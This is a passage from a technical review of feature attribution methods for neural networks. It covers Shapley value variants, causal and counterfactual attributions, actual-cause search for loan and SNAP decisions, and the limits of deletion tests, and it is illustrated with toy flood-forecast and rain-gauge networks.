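| PCI, all sets equally likely | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | Share of sets that include the feature and reverse the output |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | Average rise in output when the feature arrives |
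| β, equally common contexts | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | Probability of the output when the feature is present |

Averaging allows PCI to handle larger models. In a benchmark with a 60-minute limit, exact enumeration of causes ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI continued to between 73 and 145, depending on its settings. One statement in the paper says that PCI attributed the outcome correctly at least 85 per cent of the time with up to 60 variables, and another says up to 89. Even 89 is far fewer than the number of inputs in a small colour image.

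Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can also miss a rare witness that would have revealed a cause. In the worst case, finding that witness takes as long as a full search. They also ran PCI on a commercial model that estimates house prices. PCI spread the credit over many internal variables, while SHAP concentrated it on a few. Nobody knows the correct attribution for this model, so they claim only that the method is feasible at that scale.

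### Do Shapley values reward irrelevant features?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use sufficient sets to argue against Shapley values altogether. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions and inputs, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, or a relevant one has a value of zero. Both can happen in the same prediction, which makes the irrelevant feature look more important than the relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

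The problem arises if we add a fourth input, d, to N, where d is 1 if the link to the weather station is working. If the link is down, the new network forecasts a flood as a precaution. Otherwise, it outputs whatever N would. On the night (1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are still {c} and {a, b}. The working link is irrelevant because it never helps to guarantee a flood forecast.

If all 16 combinations of inputs are equally common and serve as the background, the Shapley values are about 0.057 for the rain and the blockage, 0.141 for the alarm and −0.068 for the link. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores would put the link above the rain, even though changing the link, alone or together with other features, could not reverse the forecast.

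A defender of Shapley values can reply that −0.068 correctly measures the link's effect compared with a random night, because the working link removed one possible reason for a warning. Completeness requires the scores to include that difference, and Shapley values were never meant to find inputs that guarantee an output. If the background is changed to the baseline (0, 0, 0, 1), a dry night on which the link also works, the link scores 0 and the other features score 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

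But a poor choice of baseline can make the problem worse. If the baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0), a dry night when the link is down, the scores are (1/12, 1/12, 1/4, −5/12), and the irrelevant link has the largest score. The reply therefore works only for users who know which comparison they are making, not for those who read the scores as a list of what the forecast was based on.

Logical relevance also has weaknesses. It classifies features only as relevant or irrelevant, without measuring how much each one matters, and it requires a guarantee that the output will stay the same for every possible value of the other features. In an image classifier, where changing 20 pixels can change the label from ladybug to newt, that guarantee may require fixing most of the image, so nearly every pixel could count as relevant. The criticism based on logical relevance is therefore strongest for small models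 with a few meaningful inputs, such as those used for credit decisions.

The two papers show that misleading scores exist, but they don't show that such scores are common in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of functions with these problems for future work. When the model is small enough, computing the sufficient sets directly is safer for a user who needs to know what guarantees an output.

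### Redundant causes inside a network

Researchers who study how networks work internally often disable one component at a time and record the change in output. This is occlusion applied to hidden units, and Mueller argues that it misses redundant causes in the same way. Suppose either of two units alone can raise a third almost to its maximum. Disabling only one of them has little effect, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. In N, for example, setting the hidden unit h to 0 on (1, 1, 1) leaves the forecast at 1.

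One reason to expect redundancy in neural networks is that engineers can often remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Researchers have also found preemption in language models. Some components, known as backup heads, take over when another component is disabled. A search that disables components one at a time finds the component that was working but misses its backup. Researchers can find the backup by repeating the search with the first component still disabled.

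Mueller acknowledges that, at the time of writing, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so disabling any one of them still measurably changes the output. The performance loss from removing weights is also averaged over many inputs, so a small average loss does not show that two components were each enough for the output on the same input.

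His other objection concerns chains of causes, in which C can depend on B and B on A without C depending on A. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. A network with the same structure has a hidden unit d = relu(r) and an output 1 − relu(r − d), where r is 1 if a boulder is coming. Setting d to 0 while r is 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, but changing r and recomputing d leaves the output at 1.

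Mueller expects such failures to be normal in neural networks. Dependence is guaranteed to pass along a chain only under conditions that networks rarely meet, such as A influencing C only through B. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to change A and measure C instead of inferring the result from the links between them, but it does not show that dependence fails in most chains.

The problem also affects which components a researcher reports. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. They found a component that promotes the next item, but their diagram showed nothing feeding into it because they had kept only components with a clear effect on the final output. Mueller repeated the analysis with that component's activity as the outcome. He found earlier components that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to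 increasing sequences. Each might have little effect on the model's answer, but together they explained how the model recognises a list.

He recommends disabling components in groups, using varied inputs, and activating normally silent components as well as disabling active ones. Activating h reveals its effect, since setting it to 1 on a quiet dry night, (0, 0, 0), raises the forecast from 0 to 1. But changing the rain alone has no effect on that night or on (1, 1, 1). To discover that N uses the rain, a researcher has to change it together with another feature or test a different night, such as (1, 1, 0).

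Responsibility can also be assigned to components. Bertossi considers a circuit with an AND gate and an OR gate, which computes the same function as N when both gates work. On (1, 0, 1), the circuit should output 1 but outputs 0. A fault in the OR gate would explain the error but a fault in the AND gate would not, so the OR gate has responsibility 1 and the AND gate has responsibility 0. When several gates must be faulty together to explain an error, the method searches for the smallest such groups, the kind of search Mueller recommends.

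Mueller also called for small test models with redundancy and preemption built in. Urbaniak and colleagues ran such a test in 2026 on a synthetic causal model that contained both, and PCI gave the expected result in all ten checks. The model had known causes and only a few variables, so the test shows that a method can detect redundancy when it is present, but not how often redundancy occurs inside a language model.

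## What should happen to the other inputs when inputs depend on one another?

On the night (1, 1, 1), N still forecasts a flood if we remove only the rain. But suppose that in one town the water alarm sounds exactly when there is heavy rain and a blocked drain. Removing only the rain then gives (0, 1, 1), a dry night with the alarm sounding, which never happens in this town. If it had not rained, the alarm would have stayed silent, the input would have been (0, 1, 0), and N would have forecast no flood. Whether the rain made a difference therefore depends on whether we hold the alarm input fixed or let it change with the rain.

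Letting the other inputs follow seems more realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the network ignores.

### Two rain gauges

Suppose a roof has two rain gauges, which always agree and read 1 on half of all nights. A network receives both readings and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Tonight's input is (1, 1). The output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average, and Shapley values divide this 1/2 between the gauges.

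Janzing and colleagues use this function to compare two definitions of v(S), the output when we know only the features in S. The interventional definition sets those features to their actual values and draws the others from the data as if nothing were known about them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional definition draws the others only from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

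| Known readings | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only in the third row. If we set the second gauge to 1, the first still reads 1 on half of all nights, but if we observe that the second reads 1, we know that the first does too. Averaging over both orders gives interventional Shapley values of (1/2, 0) and conditional ones of (1/4, 1/4).

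The conditional score for the second gauge seems to violate the dummy axiom, under which a feature scores 0 if the function does not depend on it. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies only to features that never change v, and that knowing the second reading changes the conditional v even though changing that reading never changes f. So although Shapley values provably satisfy the axiom, a feature with a non-zero score may have no effect on the network.

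According to Sarpong and Commey, the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Few real datasets meet that condition, so a report of "Shapley values" is ambiguous unless it states which definition the software used.

### Intervening on the network or staying on the data

Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional definition because no input influences another inside the computer, so setting one does not change the others. The values of the features outside S are still drawn together from real cases, which preserves their dependence on one another. The method removes only the dependence between the features we set and those we don't.

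Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and used unconditional draws only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the definition should use unconditional draws instead, and they wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from "improving" the software with better conditional estimates. They report that SHAP's version for decision trees has since changed in line with their view.

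The main objection is that the interventional calculation relies on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Four networks that output x₁, x₂, the average of the two, and their product, respectively, give the same output every night because the gauges always agree. Their interventional scores on (1, 1) are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4), while the conditional scores are (1/4, 1/4) for all four. The first network does ignore the second gauge, but that claim concerns only nights when the gauges disagree. Training does not push a large network towards sensible outputs on such inputs, so its interventional scores can reflect arbitrary features of how it extrapolates.

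Christopher Frye and colleagues have argued for explanations that stay on the data manifold, the region of input space where real inputs lie. Such explanations require conditional expectations, which are hard to estimate when there are many features. The investigator usually has to fit a second model to estimate them, and that model's errors affect the attribution scores.

Engineers also have good reason to care about inputs that are missing from the training data, because those inputs may occur later. If the second gauge breaks and reads 0 on a wet night, the network will receive (1, 0), and the interventional score of 0 correctly implies that the fault won't matter. Someone who falsifies a single entry on a loan application creates the same kind of input.

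*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and colleagues, argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. This seems right if the user states which question the scores should answer. Suppose a lender's model reads applicants' occupation but not their sex, and the two are closely related. Interventional scores give sex 0, which is the correct answer for an auditor who asks whether the model uses it. Conditional scores give sex some credit, which could alert the auditor that women are receiving different decisions from men. But conditional scores can't show whether the model reads sex directly, and the remedy may depend on that.

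### A causal graph over the inputs

The conditional definition lets the other inputs follow as evidence, so learning an effect changes what we expect of its cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes letting them follow only as causation allows. The paper keeps the idea of an intervention but applies it to the features in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

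When we set a feature, anything it causes may change, but its own causes stay the same. To determine what changes, the user supplies a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that could all have produced the same data. The table applies these structures to a network that outputs x₁, where x₁ and x₂ always agree, again for the input (1, 1). The last column shows asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal by Frye and colleagues. These use conditional expectations and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

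| Why x₁ and x₂ agree | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| x₂ causes x₁ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |
| Something else causes both | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Each influences the other | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The rain gauges belong in the third row, because the rain determines both readings. Forcing the second gauge to read 1 does not change the first gauge's reading, so the second gauge scores 0. If x₂ were instead a switch that turned on the device measured by x₁, setting the switch would change x₁, which the network uses. The switch would then deserve some credit, all of it for its indirect effect through x₁. Heskes and colleagues split each causal score into direct and indirect parts, so a user can see that the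 network doesn't use the switch as an input.

The interventional values are the same in every row, and so are the conditional values, because neither method uses the causal graph. Asymmetric values use the graph, but they are wrong in the third row, where neither gauge's reading causes the other's. There, the graph allows both orderings of the inputs, and the conditional expectation treats one reading as if it could change the other.

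Lewis's theory gives a reason to reject that treatment. In the closest world where the second gauge reads 0, it still rained and that gauge failed. Lewis excluded reasoning from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect, so we can't infer from the second gauge's reading that the night would have been dry and the first gauge would have read 0 too.

Causal Shapley values are consistent with this ban for the causal relations between features in the world. Interventional values are consistent with it for the network's inputs inside the computer, which have no causal links between them. Conditional values violate it whenever the known feature is an effect of the others or shares a cause with them. Conditional values are still legitimate measures of evidence, because the second gauge is a good guide to what the network will output. But they don't support a claim that the output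 would have been different if the second reading had been different.

Heskes and colleagues tested their method, which works for any predictor, on an ensemble of decision trees that predicts daily bicycle hire in Washington. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 hires for the first day and 6,241 for the second. With interventional values, temperature got most of the credit for both predictions, and the explanations for the two days were nearly the same. With asymmetric values, most of the credit went to the season, which affects the temperature. With causal values, season and temperature shared the credit, and the split differed between the two days.

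Heskes and colleagues cite norm theory in preferring the causal explanation, since 13 degrees is unusually warm for December but not for October. This is a plausible account of what a person would find informative, but they had no user study to support it. The interventional values would still be more useful to an engineer checking what happens if the temperature sensor drifts, because a faulty sensor doesn't change the season.

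Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can change when someone adds an arrow with zero influence, as the staircase network X shows. If the two switches are independent and each is up half the time, each scores 1/4 whenever the light is on. Adding a zero-influence arrow from the bottom switch to the top one changes neither the data nor the network, but the bottom switch must now come first in every order. Its asymmetric score becomes 0, and the top switch's becomes 1/2. Causal values stay at 1/4 each.

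A complete causal graph is rarely available. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask only for a partial order of the features, such as season before weather, and a judgement about whether features in the same group share a hidden cause or influence one another. A wrong judgement changes the scores, so causal Shapley values are only as reliable as the causal structure the user supplies.

### Actual causes of a loan decision

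Dependence between inputs also changes which inputs are actual causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition. If all inputs are independent, N's forecast on (1, 1, 1) has two actual causes, the rain and the alarm together and the blockage and the alarm together. In the town where the alarm sounds only when rain meets a blocked drain, removing the rain also silences the alarm, so the rain is a cause by itself. The same is true of the blockage, and the alarm is no longer part of any minimal cause.

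Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) automate this kind of analysis in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They combine a trained network with a structural causal model of its inputs and compute every minimal actual cause of a prediction. In their main example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default from five yes-or-no features: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. In the causal model, income influences expenses, both influence cashflow, and cashflow and the guarantor influence exposure.

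One applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, with no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network outputs 0.66, and the bank counts anything from 0.5 up as high risk. The algorithm finds two causes:

- **High expenses.** Changing them to low affects no other feature, and the score falls to 0.41.
- **Negative cashflow, with exposure held fixed.** If the cashflow becomes positive and exposure follows its equation, the applicant remains high risk. If exposure keeps its actual value, the score falls below 0.5.

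The second cause shows that the way a causal model encodes exceptions can affect which causes the algorithm reports. Normally, negative cashflow without a guarantor leads to unsecured exposure. This applicant is an exception, and the model represents exceptions with a hidden switch that reverses the rule. The model therefore implies that a positive cashflow would create unsecured exposure for her. This makes little financial sense, and an applicant who escapes a rule in one case need not follow the opposite rule in others.

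For a second applicant, the causal model gives a cause with fewer features than we would get by treating the inputs as independent. The network again predicts high risk, and the applicant has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure, a guarantor and no negative cashflow. Changing income alone lowers the risk below 0.5 under the causal model, because expenses and the features downstream of them change in response, whereas no single change is enough when the inputs are independent.

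### Searching by bounds

A direct search would try every possible set of causes and, for each set, every way of splitting the remaining features into those that follow their equations and those that keep their actual values. With 28 features, this gives about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations.

Strobel and colleagues avoid most of them by testing many at once:

1. Choose a possible cause, starting with single features, and change its value.
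2. Leave the treatment of the other features undecided, and calculate the lowest and highest value that each could take.
3. Pass these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that must contain the output.
4. If the whole range is on the high-risk side, discard all the combinations it covers. If the whole range is on the low-risk side, record a cause.
5. If the range crosses the threshold, decide how to treat one more feature and repeat the calculation for both options.

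For the first applicant's income, the initial range is 0.08 to 1.00, which is too wide to show whether income is a cause by itself. After the algorithm splits on cashflow and then on expenses, all four ranges are on the high-risk side, so income is not a cause by itself. The ranges can be wider than necessary but not too narrow, so a loose range slows the algorithm but doesn't make the answer wrong. Once the algorithm has found a cause, it skips every larger set that contains it.

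On synthetic problems with a 180-second time limit, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. A direct search failed from 22 variables onward. On problems with 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly affected the running time. The number of inputs is therefore the main obstacle, and even a short prompt could exceed the limit if every word counted as a variable.

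Restricting the search to causes with at most eight features let the algorithm solve some problems with 56 variables. But in the unrestricted runs, only 59.4 per cent of the minimal causes were that small. The algorithm also requires yes-or-no features, so income has to be coded as "high" or "not high". Someone must also supply the causal model, and the guarantee that the algorithm finds every cause applies only within that model.

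Strobel and colleagues also ran the synthetic problems with all the causal links between inputs removed. They found 59 per cent more causes this way, but only a third of the minimal causes in the linked model. Of the causes found without the links, 74.3 per cent still changed the output when the links were restored but contained more features than necessary, as the rain and the alarm together do in N.

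### Which households to review

Strobel and colleagues then applied the algorithm to the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. Officials reinvestigate a sample of households each year to find errors in benefit decisions. The network used 20 yes-or-no features to predict which households had such errors. Ten were basic facts, such as whether the household had an elderly member. The other ten, such as whether the household had an elderly or disabled member, followed from these under federal rules.

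When inputs depend on one another, changing one feature alone can create a contradiction. For example, a household with an elderly member must also count as having "an elderly or disabled member", but the network takes these as separate inputs and will compute an output even if the first is true and the second is false.

The households that the network flagged in the test data had only 11 distinct combinations of features, and the study analysed them all. The algorithm found a median of 23 minimal causes per household when it applied the rules, and 50 when it treated the features as independent. Of the 1,118 causes that the independent version found across the 11 cases, Strobel and colleagues classed 167 (14.9 per cent) as spurious under their causal model. Another 166 exactly matched a cause found with the rules in place.

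Strobel and colleagues counted a cause as "spurious" if the household would still be flagged after they changed the cause's features and let the derived facts follow. The Halpern-Pearl definition is more lenient because it allows other variables, called witnesses, to keep their actual values. If every other variable is a witness, the result is exactly the input that the independent version tested. All 1,118 causes therefore meet the definition's counterfactual condition and can fail the definition only by containing a smaller cause.

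In the loan example, changing the first applicant's cashflow removes the high-risk label only if exposure stays fixed. The check used for SNAP would classify this cause as spurious, although the algorithm correctly reports it as an actual cause. The 14.9 per cent figure is best read as the share of reported causes that, when changed, would not remove the flag if the derived facts were updated to match. It is still a useful warning for a caseworker, who cannot change a derived fact without changing the facts behind it.

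The study is a preprint, and its causal model omits parts of the real rules, including deductions and state waivers. The network was also weak, with 62.8 per cent accuracy on the test households, compared with 60.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Strobel and colleagues point out that a fuller causal model or a better network could change the share of spurious causes. The more general result is that treating inputs as independent can multiply the number of reasons reported for a decision, and a median of 23 is already more than most people could use.

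### Shapley values for the particular case

Causal Shapley values describe what would happen on average if we set a feature's value. Someone asking about one decision may instead want to know what would have happened in that case had the feature been different. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) propose counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*.

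One method starts from the natural total effect. For a set of features Z, this is the actual outcome minus the outcome the same case would have had if Z had taken its values from another, randomly chosen case. The causal model determines what values the features outside Z would then take, given the background conditions of the actual case. To score a feature, the method adds it to Z, records how much the effect changes, and averages that change over all orders in which the features can be added.

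A pump controlled by a switch shows how this differs from a causal Shapley value. Suppose half of all pumps run when their switch is up, and the other half are wired in reverse and run when it is down. In each group, half of the switches are up. The network's inputs are the switch position and whether the pump is running, but it outputs only whether the pump is running. One pump is running with its switch up.

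Across all cellars, setting the switch to "up" leaves the chance that the pump is running at 1/2, so the causal Shapley values are 0 for the switch and 1/2 for the pump. But the two readings show how this cellar is wired, and here the pump would have stopped if the switch had been down. The counterfactual Shapley values are therefore 1/4 each. They include the switch's effect in this cellar, which cancels out in the average across cellars because it has the opposite sign in half of them.

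Lee and colleagues set three requirements for such scores. First, a feature that could not have affected the outcome in any case consistent with the observations must score 0. Second, the scores should detect causation whenever some method that meets the first requirement can detect it. Third, if two causes have the same effect, the more abnormal one should get the higher score, which explains why people blame a forest fire on lightning and not on the oxygen in the air. Lee and colleagues prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet the first and third requirements, and that they meet the second for almost all causal models. They claim that no earlier method meets all three.

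But background conditions are usually hidden. The pump example works because two readings reveal the wiring completely. If some pumps also started at random, we could not be sure that this pump would have stopped. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues could calculate only bounds on the scores from interventional data.

### Features as evidence about the world

Many people use attributions to learn about a disease or a market, and only indirectly about a network. Conditional Shapley values seem suited to this, since they follow the data, but they can mislead even with two features and unlimited data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate the problem with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C, diabetes Y (1 if present, 0 if not) and random variation U:

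G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Suppose G is 129. If C was 110, breakfast explains the reading, because 85 + 44 = 129. If C was 10, breakfast brings the reading only to 89, and diabetes would explain the other 40. For a given glucose reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely. Conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, so a reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

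Breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example, and become associated only when we hold glucose, their common effect, fixed. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the arrows from breakfast and diabetes collide at glucose. They call breakfast a suppressor variable, because it helps remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

Martin and Haufe change how the Shapley calculation treats the context, meaning the features already added. Their cc-Shapley values, short for causal context Shapley values, observe the feature that they score but intervene on the context:

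E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If someone sets glucose to 129 from outside, neither the reading nor breakfast carries information about diabetes, so breakfast scores 0. A high glucose reading still gets a positive score, because the method observes glucose when scoring it, and diabetes raises glucose. Intervening on glucose when scoring it would remove this positive score, since changing a patient's blood sugar does not change whether they have diabetes.

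Scoring each feature alone would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that are informative only in combination. In the staircase example, if half of the switches of each kind are up, neither switch predicts the light by itself, although the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe's method can detect such combinations, but like causal Shapley values, it needs a causal graph.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular attribution methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Whether Shapley values do so can depend on how the method defines the value function v. The criticism is sound if a user reads the scores as risk factors, but weaker if the user is asking about the network. A network trained to predict diabetes from both features should lower its estimate after a large breakfast,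 because that makes its predictions more accurate. If a nurse recorded the wrong breakfast, the prediction would change, and a user who saw a score of 0 for breakfast would have no warning of this.

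## Can an attribution predict what the network would do if an input changed?

People often read an attribution score as a prediction, taking a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of 0 to mean that changing it would have no effect. In 2021, for example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the rules that decide who may join a cancer trial, and concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite this conclusion as an example of a common practice, and prove that reading scores this way is unreliable with both SHAP and integrated gradients.

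### One score, three responses

Suppose three networks estimate the depth of water in a cellar, in centimetres, from the rainfall r alone:

- F = relu(r − 1)
- G = 2relu(r) − 3relu(r − 1)
- K = relu(r) − relu(r − 1)

In F, water starts to collect once rainfall passes 1. In G, a pump starts at that point and lowers the water level, and in K, an overflow pipe keeps the level constant.

| Network | r = 0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | Score for the rain at r = 2 |
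|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a dry night as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the rain a score of 1 in all three networks. Rain is the only feature, so completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference between the estimates for the two nights. The scores are correct, since each network estimates 1 centimetre more water than on a dry night. But a householder can't tell from them whether slightly more rain would raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

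Networks that respond identically near the input can also have different scores. The network relu(r − 1) + 3relu(1 − r) agrees with F whenever rainfall is above 1, but it outputs 3 on a dry night. Its score at r = 2 is therefore −2, even though more rain would raise its output by the same amount as in F.

The gradient separates the three networks, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0 at r = 2, but it can mispredict the effects of larger changes. If G's slope of −1 continued down to r = 0, the estimate for a dry night would be 3 centimetres instead of 0.

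### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds to one feature near its actual value. The output might rise or fall with the feature, for example, or it might change or stay flat. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if a network adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole network. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
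- **The baseline is far enough away.** The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the background distribution lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- **The class of possible networks is rich enough.** For each response that the user wants to test, the class contains networks that respond in this way near the input and follow straight lines, with a bend where needed, further away. Relu networks of moderate size can do this.

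The user may apply any rule to the scores, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks that fit the first hypothesis, that the user accepts it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all networks that fit the second, that the user rejects the first. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 1/2 on both. The theorem states that, for every rule,

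specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule can therefore guarantee a better combination than guessing does. The proof generalises the example of F and G:

1. Take two rival responses, such as rising and falling, and pick any score φ.
2. Build a network that depends only on the feature in question and has the first response near the input. Further away, bend its output until its average over the background distribution is exactly φ below its output at the input.
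3. Completeness and linearity now force this feature's score to be φ and every other score to be 0.
4. Build a second network in the same way, with the second response and the same φ.
5. The user sees identical scores for the two networks, so any rule rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability, q, for both. The specificity is then at most 1 − q and the sensitivity at most q.

The theorem assumes continuous features, but a similar problem arises with inputs of 0 and 1. For N on the night (1, 1, 0), the rain and the blockage each have a Shapley value of 1/2. They would have the same values for a network that outputs (a + b)/2, and for one that outputs 1 whenever it rains or the drain is blocked. Without the rain, the three networks would output 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively.

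### How often do the scores mislead?

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so a user might still do well with typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider curves of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope differ in sign in a quarter to a half of cases if the background average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1.

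That range seems to need a further condition on the background. If n is 2 and the background has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the signs differ in about 30 per cent of cases. A single baseline at 0.8 also meets the stated condition (its square is 0.64), but the signs then differ in only about 2 per cent of cases, because a baseline so close to the input gives almost the same slope as the gradient.

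They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, then checked how well the feature's score predicted which way the output moved and whether the output varied more than it did for 80 per cent of other features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to chance.

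Part of the failure to predict direction comes from how the experiment used the scores. Suppose a network outputs 2r, where r is the amount of rain, the input is r = 1 and the baseline is r = 3. The score for rain is −4, although more rain would raise the output. Dividing the score by the difference between input and baseline (1 − 3 = −2) gives the correct slope of 2, but the experiment didn't do this.

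Users who treat a positive score as a reason to increase a feature make the same mistake, so the test is realistic. Interpreting the scores more carefully could give better results on nearly linear networks. The missing division may also help explain why integrated gradients usually did worse with a baseline of average values, which many inputs fall below, than with a baseline of minimum values. The theorem would still apply if the division were added, because it covers every possible rule for interpreting the scores.

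### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. One run at r = 2.5 distinguishes F, G and K. A vaguer question, such as whether any change to a watermark could affect a diagnosis, requires many runs.

They show how many are enough if the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. Such a network can't hide a rise of ε in a very narrow spike, because the base of the spike must be at least 2ε/L wide unless it is cut off at the edge of the range. In a range of length δ, a randomly chosen value lands on the spike with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ). The probability that n random values detect it is then

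1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, the range is 0.1 long, and a rise of 0.01 matters, then ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of finding the effect and twenty have a 99 per cent chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee also requires a value for L, and a tight one is hard to calculate for a large network. Someone who has only a letter listing reasons can't run the lender's model.

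Despite the theorem, SHAP and integrated gradients still correctly divide the difference from the baseline according to their own rules. A user may also know something about the network besides its scores. For example, if its design ensures that more rain never lowers the estimate, the user can rule out G before computing anything.

### Deleting the highest-scoring features

Researchers often evaluate attributions with a deletion test. They remove features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and record the network's output after each step. If the output falls quickly, they conclude that the attribution found the features that mattered. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores features in the same order.

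Both tests require replacement values for the missing features, and the choice of values can determine which method scores better. Suppose a network detects edges by computing x₁ − x₂, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring patches, where 0 is black and 1 is white. On the input (0.8, 0.1), the output is 0.7.

| Baseline and replacement | Score of patch 1 | Score of patch 2 | Output after deleting patch 1 | Output after deleting patch 2 |
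|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| White | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

An attribution with a black baseline ranks patch 1 first. It does well in a deletion test that paints patches black, but badly in one that paints them white, because painting patch 1 white raises the output. An attribution with a white baseline has the opposite results. Both attributions are exact, so the difference in their scores reflects only whether the baseline matches the test's replacement colour.

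Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Blacking out thousands of scattered pixels in a photograph may lower a classifier's confidence simply because the image looks strange, even if the object is still easy to recognise. The attribution then scores well on the test whether or not it found important evidence.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to get around this problem. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better on this test than a random ranking of pixels.

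But the attribution was meant to explain the original network, not the retrained one. In the example of the two rain gauges that always agree, the network reads only the first, so an attribution that gives all the credit to that gauge is correct. If we delete that gauge from the data and retrain, the new network learns to read the second and loses no accuracy. ROAR would count the correct attribution as a failure, because it measures whether the remaining data can replace a feature, not whether the original network used it.

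Peter Hase and colleagues suggested in 2021 that developers instead train the original network on inputs with missing features, so that inputs with deletions resemble its training data. The same network can then be used throughout the test. This only helps people who control the training, and it may change how the network uses its features.

### Scoring against known causes

An alternative is to train networks on functions simple enough that we can compute the causes of every output. Julian Tritscher and colleagues did this in 2020 with a few handwritten logical formulas. They counted an input as relevant if it decided the value of the part of the formula it belonged to. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly object in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) that both inputs matter in "true or true", yet neither is decisive, because changing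 either one alone leaves the result true. They instead measure an input's responsibility, which is higher when fewer other inputs have to change to make that input decisive.

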